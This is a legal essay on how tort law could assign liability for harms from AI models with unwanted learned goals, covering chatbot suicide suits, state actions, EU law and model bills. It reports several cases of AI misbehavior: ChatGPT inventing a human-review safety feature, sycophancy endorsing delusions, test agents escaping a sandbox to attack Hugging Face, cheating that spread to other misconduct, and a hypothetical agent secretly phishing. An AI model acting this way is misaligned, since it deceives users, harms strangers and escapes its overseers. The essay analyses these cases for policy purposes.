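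In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of service and ignored repeated suggestions that he seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). None of these arguments requires the model's behavior to have been unexpected.

Later suits follow a similar pattern. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old blame his suicide on negligence and a defective design, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Another suit concerns a man named Joshua, who died in August 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents many of the plaintiffs, says ChatGPT had told him that if he described imminent plans for suicide, the conversation would go to human reviewers and then to the police. He spent hours giving such details, but there was no review system.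 His family pleads strict liability and negligence for both design and warnings. ChatGPT's false claim is perhaps the conduct in these suits that is hardest to describe as a design choice, because OpenAI had no evident reason to want its model to invent a safety feature. The warning claim fits better, since OpenAI could have told users that no one was reviewing their conversations.

California's courts are now handling many of the suits together in a proceeding titled the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI says in its filings there that ChatGPT is a "software-based service" and not a product, according to the National Law Review. Judges in earlier social media cases disagreed on a similar question. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge considered each challenged feature separately. Considering features separately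 would help plaintiffs who complain about memory or age checks more than those who complain about a goal that affects everything a model does.

### Florida and the state attorneys general

Two people injured or bereaved by a crime may have a harder case than a user's own family, because someone else's decision comes between the chatbot and the harm. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), one of two nearly identical complaints filed in federal court on July 14, 2026, blames OpenAI for designing, promoting and releasing a product that allegedly assisted and encouraged him. It opens by quoting Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from conduct of that kind, but Florida has not adopted his rule.

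Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This foreseeability argument concerns the user's crime rather than the behavior of OpenAI's own model. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October a widow whose husband died in the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

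Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. Florida raised similar concerns. The complaints describe chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

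A deception claim concerns the gap between what a company said and what its product did, so a state does not have to decide whether the gap came from the design, an error in production or something in training that nobody understands. It is harder to decide which statements count. A state can easily test a promise to parents that an app is suitable for teenagers against the facts, but not a general statement that a company takes safety seriously.

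The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The Raines make the same argument, and it has the same weakness.

### California's nuisance claim over escaped agents

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed on November 16, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

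The facts resemble the intrusions in Case C, and product liability has the same gap because OpenAI had not sold the models. California instead relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on *public nuisance*, an old doctrine that requires neither a sale nor a defect. It lets officials act against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. In its complaint, California dismisses the idea of "rogue" systems as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed the usual safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. In negligence terms, the fault lies in how people ran the test, regardless of what the models were pursuing.

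Whether OpenAI knew of the danger is likely to be central to the case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the complaint says go back nearly a decade, therefore help the state's case. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to being the one sued, but it also suggests the danger was well known.

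The state wants civil penalties and an order changing how OpenAI works. Those remedies could prevent another attack, but they wouldn't compensate the organizations whose systems the agents entered. Those organizations would have to sue for negligence and prove damage that negligence law recognizes.

### Laws that bar the autonomy defense

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, and the law expressly allows them to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

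AB 316 only bars a developer from arguing that the model acted on its own, as if it were an independent wrongdoer. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen how the model would act, which is the more important argument for emergent misbehavior. The law also does not classify the harm, so a plaintiff must still prove a defect or negligence under existing law.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a more ambitious model bill for state legislatures. Under the bill, a frontier model is a product even if the developer supplies it as an online service. A harmful output counts as the product of the model whether or not anyone foresaw it. A developer cannot argue in its defense that the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

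The bill keeps manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn, but does not specify which of them covers a learned goal. Its ban on the "contrary to its design" defense matters mostly in design claims, where a developer might argue that the misbehavior was not part of its design. In manufacturing claims, the victim has to prove a departure from the design, so a developer that said its model had acted contrary to its design would be conceding the main point.

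The effect on foreseeability is less clear. In most states, foreseeable risk is an element that the plaintiff has to prove in a design claim, rather than a defense that the defendant raises. A developer that calls a risk unforeseeable could therefore argue that it is not raising a defense, only pointing out that the plaintiff has not proved a foreseeable risk. The clause about unforeseen outputs weakens that argument but may not defeat it, because a specific output can be unforeseen while the general risk is foreseeable. If the drafters want to remove foreseeability altogether, they should say so directly.

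The bill would also require a court deciding whether a model was defective to consider whether people could realistically have stopped it in time, how well the developer tested it before release, and whether the developer's risk management covered "emergent capabilities". Ramakrishnan worries that product claims distract jurors from a company's procedures, but these factors would direct jurors' attention to them. They would also make a defect claim more like a negligence claim. One provision clearly favors victims by requiring developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years and allowing a court to draw an adverse inference if they fail to produce them.

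### The AI LEAD Act and "unexpected skills or behaviors"

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, addresses how to classify AI harm more directly than any other American proposal discussed here. It would create a federal right to sue the developer of an AI system. Its definition of "design" covers training, testing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data, as well as "the usual result" of the intended development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product.

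Under that definition, the flattery in Case A is part of the design, although OpenAI never wanted it. But if only one of ten identical training runs produced a flatterer, its flattery would not be the "usual result", so it would look more like a manufacturing defect.

Even if the behavior is classified as design, the bill requires the claimant to prove lack of reasonable care, a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design that was available at the time of sale. It drops the last requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", and it includes the malfunction rule from section 3 of the Third Restatement. A developer could still win by showing that the behavior was unexpected and unforeseeable.

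The victim would have two other options. One is to use the bill's provision that makes a developer strictly liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer took all possible care. The phrase comes from section 402A of the Second Restatement, and the bill doesn't explain how such a condition differs from a defective design. To avoid having to prove carelessness, the victim would argue that an unwanted goal is a defective condition. The developer would reply that a learned goal falls within the definition of design, and that Congress is unlikely to have written detailed requirements for design claims if plaintiffs could ignore them. The developer's reading seems better, but a court could accept either.

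Warranty is the more promising option. The bill would make a developer liable if its product failed to match an "express warranty", which it defines to include any material promise or description relating to the product. A statement in a behavior specification that a model will not flatter users might qualify. The victim could then compare the specification with the transcript, as in a manufacturing defect claim, without having to persuade a judge that the specification counts as the product's intended design. The rule would also give developers a reason to write their specifications as aims rather than promises.

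The bill also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which negligence law usually excludes. It would not help much with Case C, because its design and strict liability provisions refer to the time of sale or distribution, and a model in a pre-release test has not been sold or distributed.

### Proposals on hacking by AI agents

The Hugging Face attack moved Congress toward a different body of law, computer crime. On September 30, 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on liability for "rogue" agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position on liability as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He and Senator Chris Murphy then proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

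Hacking laws normally depend on what a person intended, but nobody may have intended an intrusion by an AI agent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts see no clear-cut answer under existing law. A US senator has proposed a bill to address the problem, according to a news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). Under the bill, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

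For developers, this is close to a negligence standard. The difference is that a plaintiff would only have to show that the company should have known about the model's ability, rather than that it should have foreseen an attack of this general kind. Anthropic's intrusions happened during tests designed to measure hacking ability, so a developer in that position could hardly deny knowing about that ability. It could be liable even if it had no reason to think its model would attack a stranger. The dispute would then be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and failing to isolate a hacking test from the internet is hard to defend as reasonable.

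Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in the House a week after the hearing. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Consumer-based tests work worst for third parties, who are strangers to the product.

Courts may also get guidance from the American Law Institute, which in 2024 approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute writes Principles rather than a Restatement when there is too little settled law to restate, so the project can recommend rules that no court has adopted. Its reporter, or lead drafter, is Mark Geistfeld, and given his published views, consumer expectations will probably play some part in it.

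### Europe's single test of defect

European law avoids much of this argument because it doesn't separate manufacturing, design and warning defects. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law, imposes liability without fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so each country's own law still governs negligence.

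Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the preamble, this is the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so the same standard applies to bystanders and buyers. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A company that sold a safety filter as a separate product might therefore face something like Geistfeld's perfection tax, although the filter's failure would be only one of the circumstances considered.

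The directive expressly includes software, and under its preamble this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be unlikely to succeed. Information, however, is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the older directive, a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also just information. The best reply is that a model's answers are produced by its own tendencies, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's error. European courts have not yet settled this question, which is similar to the distinction in *Garcia*.

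The directive also covers products that change after sale, and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates, the court judges its safety as of when that control ends. The manufacturer generally can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect was caused by its own software update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behavior causes harm. Preambles aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the text. That passage concerns learning after sale, but its reasoning applies equally to a goal acquired in training.

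### Presumptions and the defense of undiscoverable risk

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The preamble's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, so the presumption would have applied to Gladys Escola's case.

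Another presumption seems especially suited to AI cases. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*, and the court must then presume it. The preamble mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how the AI system works to show that they face this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would have to explain its own training process. *Barker* puts a manufacturer in roughly the same position when a California jury weighs risks against benefits.

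The main obstacle for victims is the defense in Article 11 for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, even if the company and its competitors did not have it. Member states may remove the defense for some kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

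Unlike American design law, this defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it. A developer that knew its model sometimes attacked strangers, but had no way to train out the behavior, might escape an American design claim because there was no reasonable alternative, but the lack of a fix would not be a defense in Europe.

### Cases A and B under the directive

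Neither case would fall under the new directive on its actual dates, so suppose that both happened in Europe in 2027.

A user harmed by the sycophantic update in Case A would argue that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot that doesn't endorse dangerous delusions. The user would not have to classify the flattery as a manufacturing or design defect. Ordinary flattery would not make the chatbot defective under this test, because it isn't unsafe. The user would also need to have suffered a kind of harm the directive recognizes. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological damage, so a diagnosed psychotic episode would count but embarrassment would not.

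The earlier version of GPT-4o would be less decisive evidence of a defect than in an American design claim, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The rollback itself would help the user, because courts must consider the manufacturer's safety interventions under Article 7, while American federal courts generally exclude later improvements as proof of a defect. The defense of undiscoverable risk would almost certainly fail, since OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch and a test could have measured it. Causation would remain the main difficulty, though a court might presume it if the user showed that a link was likely.

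Case B, where the cheating spreads, raises the harder question of what counts as discoverable. Suppose a model that learned to cheat in training later deleted a user's files. A developer that released the model after the findings of 2025 could not say that scientists were unaware of the danger. Under a rule like this one, even a developer that released it before February 2025 would have had trouble. Nobody had yet shown that the misconduct spreads, but Betley and colleagues found it by asking a model questions unrelated to its training, which any laboratory could have done earlier. The developer would answer that a defect isn't discoverable if no one has a reason to look for it. A court would have to choose between these readings, and the directive's emphasis on objective knowledge slightly favors the user.

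Who the victim is could matter more than any of this. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes or to data used for professional purposes. A hobbyist who lost family photographs could recover compensation, but a software company whose database the same model sabotaged would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

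## What each classification gives developers a reason to do

When a court classifies one model's misbehavior, other developers learn what they would be liable for. They can then change how much they spend on safety, whether they release a model, whether they test it for unwanted goals, what they publish, and how precisely they state what they want the model to do.

### Spending on safety and deciding whether to release

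The standard economic model assumes that a company minimizes the cost of its precautions plus the damages it expects to pay. Let *x* be its spending on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* the harm an accident would do. Under strict liability, the company chooses *x* to minimize:

$$x + p(x)L$$

Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident, so it has a reason to adopt each precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays only for its precautions, because it owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway. If courts set the standard by Hand's formula and the company can pay its debts, both rules lead to the same spending on precautions. A manufacturing-defect rule works like strict liability in this respect. The usual design-defect rule works more like negligence, because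 a developer that has adopted every reasonable alternative design owes nothing for the remaining accidents.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how they treat accidents that reasonable precautions don't prevent. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $50 million. Reasonable precautions cost $10 million, and even with them the model would do $60 million of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, the developer can ignore that harm and make $40 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million, so it has a reason to cancel the release, delay it or limit what the model can do. Strict liability therefore affects both whether a company engages in an activity and how carefully it does so. Negligence gives a developer reason to reconsider a release only if a jury might find the release itself unreasonable.

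The choice of liability rule matters most when the victims are not the developer's customers. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers who are harmed can switch to a competitor, which gives a developer some reason to protect them even without lawsuits. The owner of a server that an agent attacks may not be a customer, so the developer may not lose any business by failing to protect them.

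More liability can raise or lower spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the bargain between a company that supplies an AI model and another that builds a product on it. Making the supplier liable raises safety investment directly, but it also makes the venture less profitable, which leaves both companies less able to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs.

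The evidence on how companies respond to liability is indirect. Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several empirical studies found reputational harm from lawsuits to be a more effective deterrent than financial losses. Ramakrishnan also cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls. Companies evidently respond to being sued, but these findings don't establish how much more a developer would spend on safety under one rule than another. If reputation matters most, a finding of negligence may deter more than a larger payment without a finding of fault, because it means a jury thought the company was careless.

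### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The standard model assumes that the company can pay. A company is *judgment-proof* when the harm it does exceeds its assets, since victims cannot collect more than it has. If its assets are *A*, its expected cost under strict liability is only:

$$x + p(x)\min(L, A)$$

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion whose model might do $200 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 2% without a safety program, and the developer can choose among three programs that reduce it. The table gives his figures and the expected costs calculated from them, in millions of dollars.

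| Safety program | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected cost with $5 billion in assets | Expected cost with unlimited assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion in assets picks the basic program, because it bears only $50 million of the $2 billion in expected harm that program leaves. A developer with unlimited assets would pick the comprehensive program.

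Suppose the rule is negligence and courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, or choose the basic program at an expected cost of $60 million, so it complies. If courts require the comprehensive program, compliance costs $200 million and the developer does better with the basic program. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both stronger programs, but on these figures the developer would adopt only the advanced one.

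Moving from the advanced program to the comprehensive one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula requires it. But a court that insisted on the comprehensive program would drive this developer back to the basic one, so the public would be safer if the court required only the advanced program.

The results depend on the developer's wealth. Under strict liability, it would choose the advanced program once its assets passed $8 billion and the comprehensive one once they passed $37.5 billion. Under a negligence standard set at the advanced program, it would comply with assets of as little as $4 billion, but it would have no legal reason to do more however rich it became. Negligence therefore leads to more precaution by a poorer developer, and strict liability to more by a richer one, at least for a harm of this size.

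No company could pay for the worst harms. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could cite this possible defense when arguing for better testing. Under strict liability, they could argue only that testing makes a disaster less likely.

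Compulsory insurance could make up for some of the missing assets. If the developer had $5 billion in assets and $35 billion of cover, with premiums based on its safety program, the comprehensive program would be the cheapest choice. But that much cover may be hard to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones would be nearly uninsurable.

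Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than offset this by pricing each company's risk separately, monitoring its conduct and refusing cover to careless firms. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but he doesn't expect the market to produce this result by itself. He recommends a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks, designed to encourage a specialist insurer that the developers might own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

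Learned goals are hard to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists among its conditions for insurability that someone can assess the likelihood and severity of losses. An insurer can't do that well for a tendency nobody has discovered yet. Every copy of a model also shares the tendency, so many customers might claim at once.

### Whether to look for unwanted goals

Under a negligence rule, a thorough record of testing helps a developer show that it took care. But as Ramakrishnan explains, documenting a danger also gives plaintiffs evidence of what the product can do and what the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. This gives developers a reason to avoid testing. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test anyway. AI developers face less regulatory pressure to test.

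Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a tendency that would cause $40 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal it, and a fix would cost $30 million. Testing the model and fixing it if necessary would cost $7 million on average, which is less than the $8 million of harm expected without the test, so testing is worthwhile for society. But suppose that under negligence the victims could recover only $10 million, because it is hard to prove what a missing test would have shown. The developer would then expect to pay $2 million if it didn't test and $7 million if it did, so it would have a financial reason not to test.

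Strict liability makes testing cheaper than not testing if victims recover all $40 million whatever the developer knew, because not testing then costs the developer $8 million. Ramakrishnan argues that this is a partial solution at best. Even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Victims must also still prove that the model caused their injuries, and the developer's own research may be their best evidence. If they could prove causation for only half of the harm, not testing would cost the developer $4 million, and it would again do better not to test.

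Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could encourage developers to release models in a riskier way, by publishing the weights. Anyone can then run a copy privately, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas an online service can keep logs that would identify the model. This lack of evidence helps the developer avoid liability under either strict liability or negligence, but under negligence a jury might decide that publishing the weights was careless.

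Some rules give developers less reason to stay ignorant by changing who has to prove what. A California developer can hardly meet its burden of proof under *Barker* without test results, and a developer would need good records to defend itself under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

Legislatures could also make developers pay for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer loses a case over harm it did not discover and disclose, or when it hired no competent independent evaluators. In the example above, $20 million in extra damages would raise the cost of not testing from $4 million to $8 million, and testing would again be cheaper. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might have to pay personally if the company had not used independent evaluators. Tsalidis's product liability bill would have courts consider whether a developer documented any decision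 to release a model despite a known risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, takes the reward for documented care to an extreme. A developer that publishes a safety protocol, follows it, and publishes a report on the model would not be liable for critical harms, such as the death of 100 people in certain kinds of disaster, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, but the bill doesn't set a minimum standard for them. Even these requirements would not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated. A developer might miss a difference such as a new unwanted goal unless it tested the new model.

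### What to publish and how precisely to promise

Under a design-defect rule, a safety method that a developer publishes may become the alternative design a plaintiff cites in a lawsuit. Since Kutasov and colleagues published their training methods in May 2026, a developer that releases a model without anything similar may have to explain why. This should not greatly discourage a company from publishing a method it uses in all its products, because publication puts its rivals at greater legal risk. The company has more reason to keep quiet about a method it tested and left out. Anthropic disclosed this kind of information when it described the alignment environments it omitted from Mythos 5, and a plaintiff's lawyer would find that account very useful.

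Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could specify how rivals' practices affect a developer's liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe after omitting a safety precaution that at least one comparable company used, and the omission plausibly made the difference, the developer could face penalties and its directors could have to pay personally. That would help good methods spread, but it would also give developers as a group a reason to hope that none of them adopts a new precaution first.

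A manufacturing-defect rule would give developers a reason to write vague behavior specifications. If courts treated the specification as the intended design, a developer whose specification said that a model never enters a computer without permission would be liable for each unauthorized entry. The developer could avoid almost all of that liability, without changing the model, by writing instead that the model tries to act responsibly. If courts looked only at measurable release standards, developers would have a similar reason to set a pass mark of 90% rather than 99%.

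A bottler can't protect itself this way, because its workers need exact dimensions. Developers also have reasons to be precise. They use their specifications in training, so vague instructions would probably make a model harder to control, and business customers may want definite promises. A developer could keep a detailed version for its engineers and publish a vague one, but plaintiffs could demand the internal version in a lawsuit. The public would still lose a document it could use to compare a model's conduct with its developer's stated aims.

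Precise wording is less risky under the other rules. In a design claim, the main issue is whether a safer model was practicable, whatever the developer said it wanted. In a negligence claim, a detailed rule against flattery could prove that the developer foresaw the danger, but could also help show that the developer took it seriously. If liability depends on what consumers expect, a developer has a reason to promise less, but its competitors may win customers by promising more.

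### Proposals that drop the question of defect

Some proposals would let victims recover damages without classifying the flaw. Weil's is the most developed. According to Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would make developers strictly liable, require them to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and use punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks.

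The punitive damages are meant to make a developer pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Suppose a weakness in a model has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe represents $100 million of expected harm, most of which the developer would never pay. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by the same $100 million. Courts could not easily do this now because, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law greatly limits punitive damages.

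Such large awards would also give the developer a strong reason to prevent the smaller accident in the cheapest way, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil concedes this in an online comment, and would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. He also accepts that liability deters only large incidents associated with smaller, likelier ones. His scheme therefore suits a model that cheats in minor ways before it does anything worse, but is much less useful against a goal that has no visible effect until the model gets a rare opportunity.

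The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would apply only to catastrophes. It classifies the development, training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that includes blasting. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted unexpectedly. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove what went wrong when the relevant choices are hidden inside a developer's laboratory. Because the bill doesn't require a sale, it would also cover a model that a company uses only internally.

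The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The known harm in the four test cases falls far short of these thresholds. However, the bill counts deaths and injuries cumulatively over twelve months, so a chatbot that caused 100 suicides in a year could qualify. For models with published weights, the developer would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release, so the parties could dispute foreseeability, which the rest of the bill avoids.

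Strict liability of this kind would work well for a $2 billion disaster caused by a rich company. For the $200 billion harm in Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with only $5 billion to pay damages would still choose the basic safety program. The bill does little about this problem because it doesn't require insurance, even though the problem is most serious for the harms the bill covers.

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) instead sketches a federal scheme that would cover all physical injuries from the use of AI systems, large or small. The scheme is modeled on workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay fixed benefits regardless of fault, and victims would give up their tort claims. Logue sets three conditions for such a scheme. The company must be able to avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else, and must be responsive to liability. Consumers must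 be unlikely to protect themselves. The remaining risk must be insurable, which it is when accidents happen independently.

Logue would not extend this to AI that gives financial advice, because a market crash can ruin many customers at once and the developer can't control it. His third condition also makes the scheme hard to apply to learned goals. A patient given a wrong dose in Case D could fit the scheme easily. But if a widely used medical model acquired a dangerous tendency in training, thousands of patients could suffer related injuries, and the risk would look more like the market risk he excludes.

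Another approach treats the model like an employee. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that its workers commit in the course of their jobs, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, applies a similar idea to AI. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The developer would be liable if the victims proved that a person who did the same would have committed a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort depends on state of mind, the court would presume that the model had the state of mind a person behaving that way would have had, but the developer could try to rebut this.

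The Rhode Island approach suits emergent misbehavior because victims need to show only what the model did. Ramakrishnan agrees that vicarious liability could compensate victims of fraud and emotional harm, who often can't recover under negligence law. But he thinks it makes developers focus too much on the model's behavior. A developer worried about misuse of a hacking model could either train the model to refuse suspicious requests or verify users' identities before giving them access. If the developer's liability depends on whether the model behaved reasonably, the developer has some reason to choose training even when identity checks would be more effective.

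Reasonable behavior is also hard to define for a model. If nearly all competent doctors relied on the same diagnostic model, a comparison with doctors' error rates would never show that the model fell short. Ordinary vicarious liability might not cover an agent that commits a fraud unrelated to its task, or a model that someone downloads and runs independently. The Rhode Island bill, as Weil describes it, doesn't depend on resolving either problem.

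### Insurance costs, lost benefits and doubts about tort law

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that strict liability, which applies without fault, could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, because a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. The public then pays twice for the same protection, through its own premiums and through product prices. Suppose strict liability prevented $30 million of injuries a year but added $40 million a year to insurance costs that users ultimately paid. Users would be safer but $10 million a year worse off overall.

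Logue draws the opposite conclusion from health insurance. Health and disability insurers do not charge more for using risky AI products, so users have no financial reason to avoid those products unless the price includes the cost of injuries. Which argument is stronger depends on how many injuries the rule would prevent and how much the duplicate insurance would cost, and there are no good figures for either. A compensation scheme with fixed benefits might be cheaper than lawsuits. Geistfeld's objection is also weaker for third parties, who may not have bought the product and whose health insurance won't pay for a damaged database.

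Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits that developers can't charge for. The model in the earlier example would earn $50 million, cost $10 million to make reasonably safe and still do $60 million of harm. If the public also gained $100 million from it without paying the developer, its release would leave society $80 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million by releasing it.

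The rule could affect individual answers as well as whole models. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its chatbot should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer pays whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse far too often. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) would subsidize AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about doses, because the developer could take the money and still have the chatbot refuse. A subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances might work, but it would be very hard to administer.

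His objection is much stronger for misuse than for emergent misbehavior. People lose something valuable when a chatbot won't discuss medicine, but not when it stops encouraging suicide. Ramakrishnan accepts that a strict rule limited to clear malfunctions would mostly avoid the problem, since such malfunctions are good evidence of carelessness anyway. Abraham and Sharkey likewise favor different liability rules for different AI harms, and expect the reasonable amount of liability to depend partly on the availability of insurance.

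Dean Ball is more skeptical of tort law itself. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that innovation in America has often depended on limits to liability, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches and most software. His examples show that lawmakers sometimes grant these limits for technologies they value, but not that the limits caused the technologies' success. Ball suggests protecting developers from lawsuits if they accept a central regulator or follow industry best practices. His skepticism is only partial, since a statute he drafted, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI.

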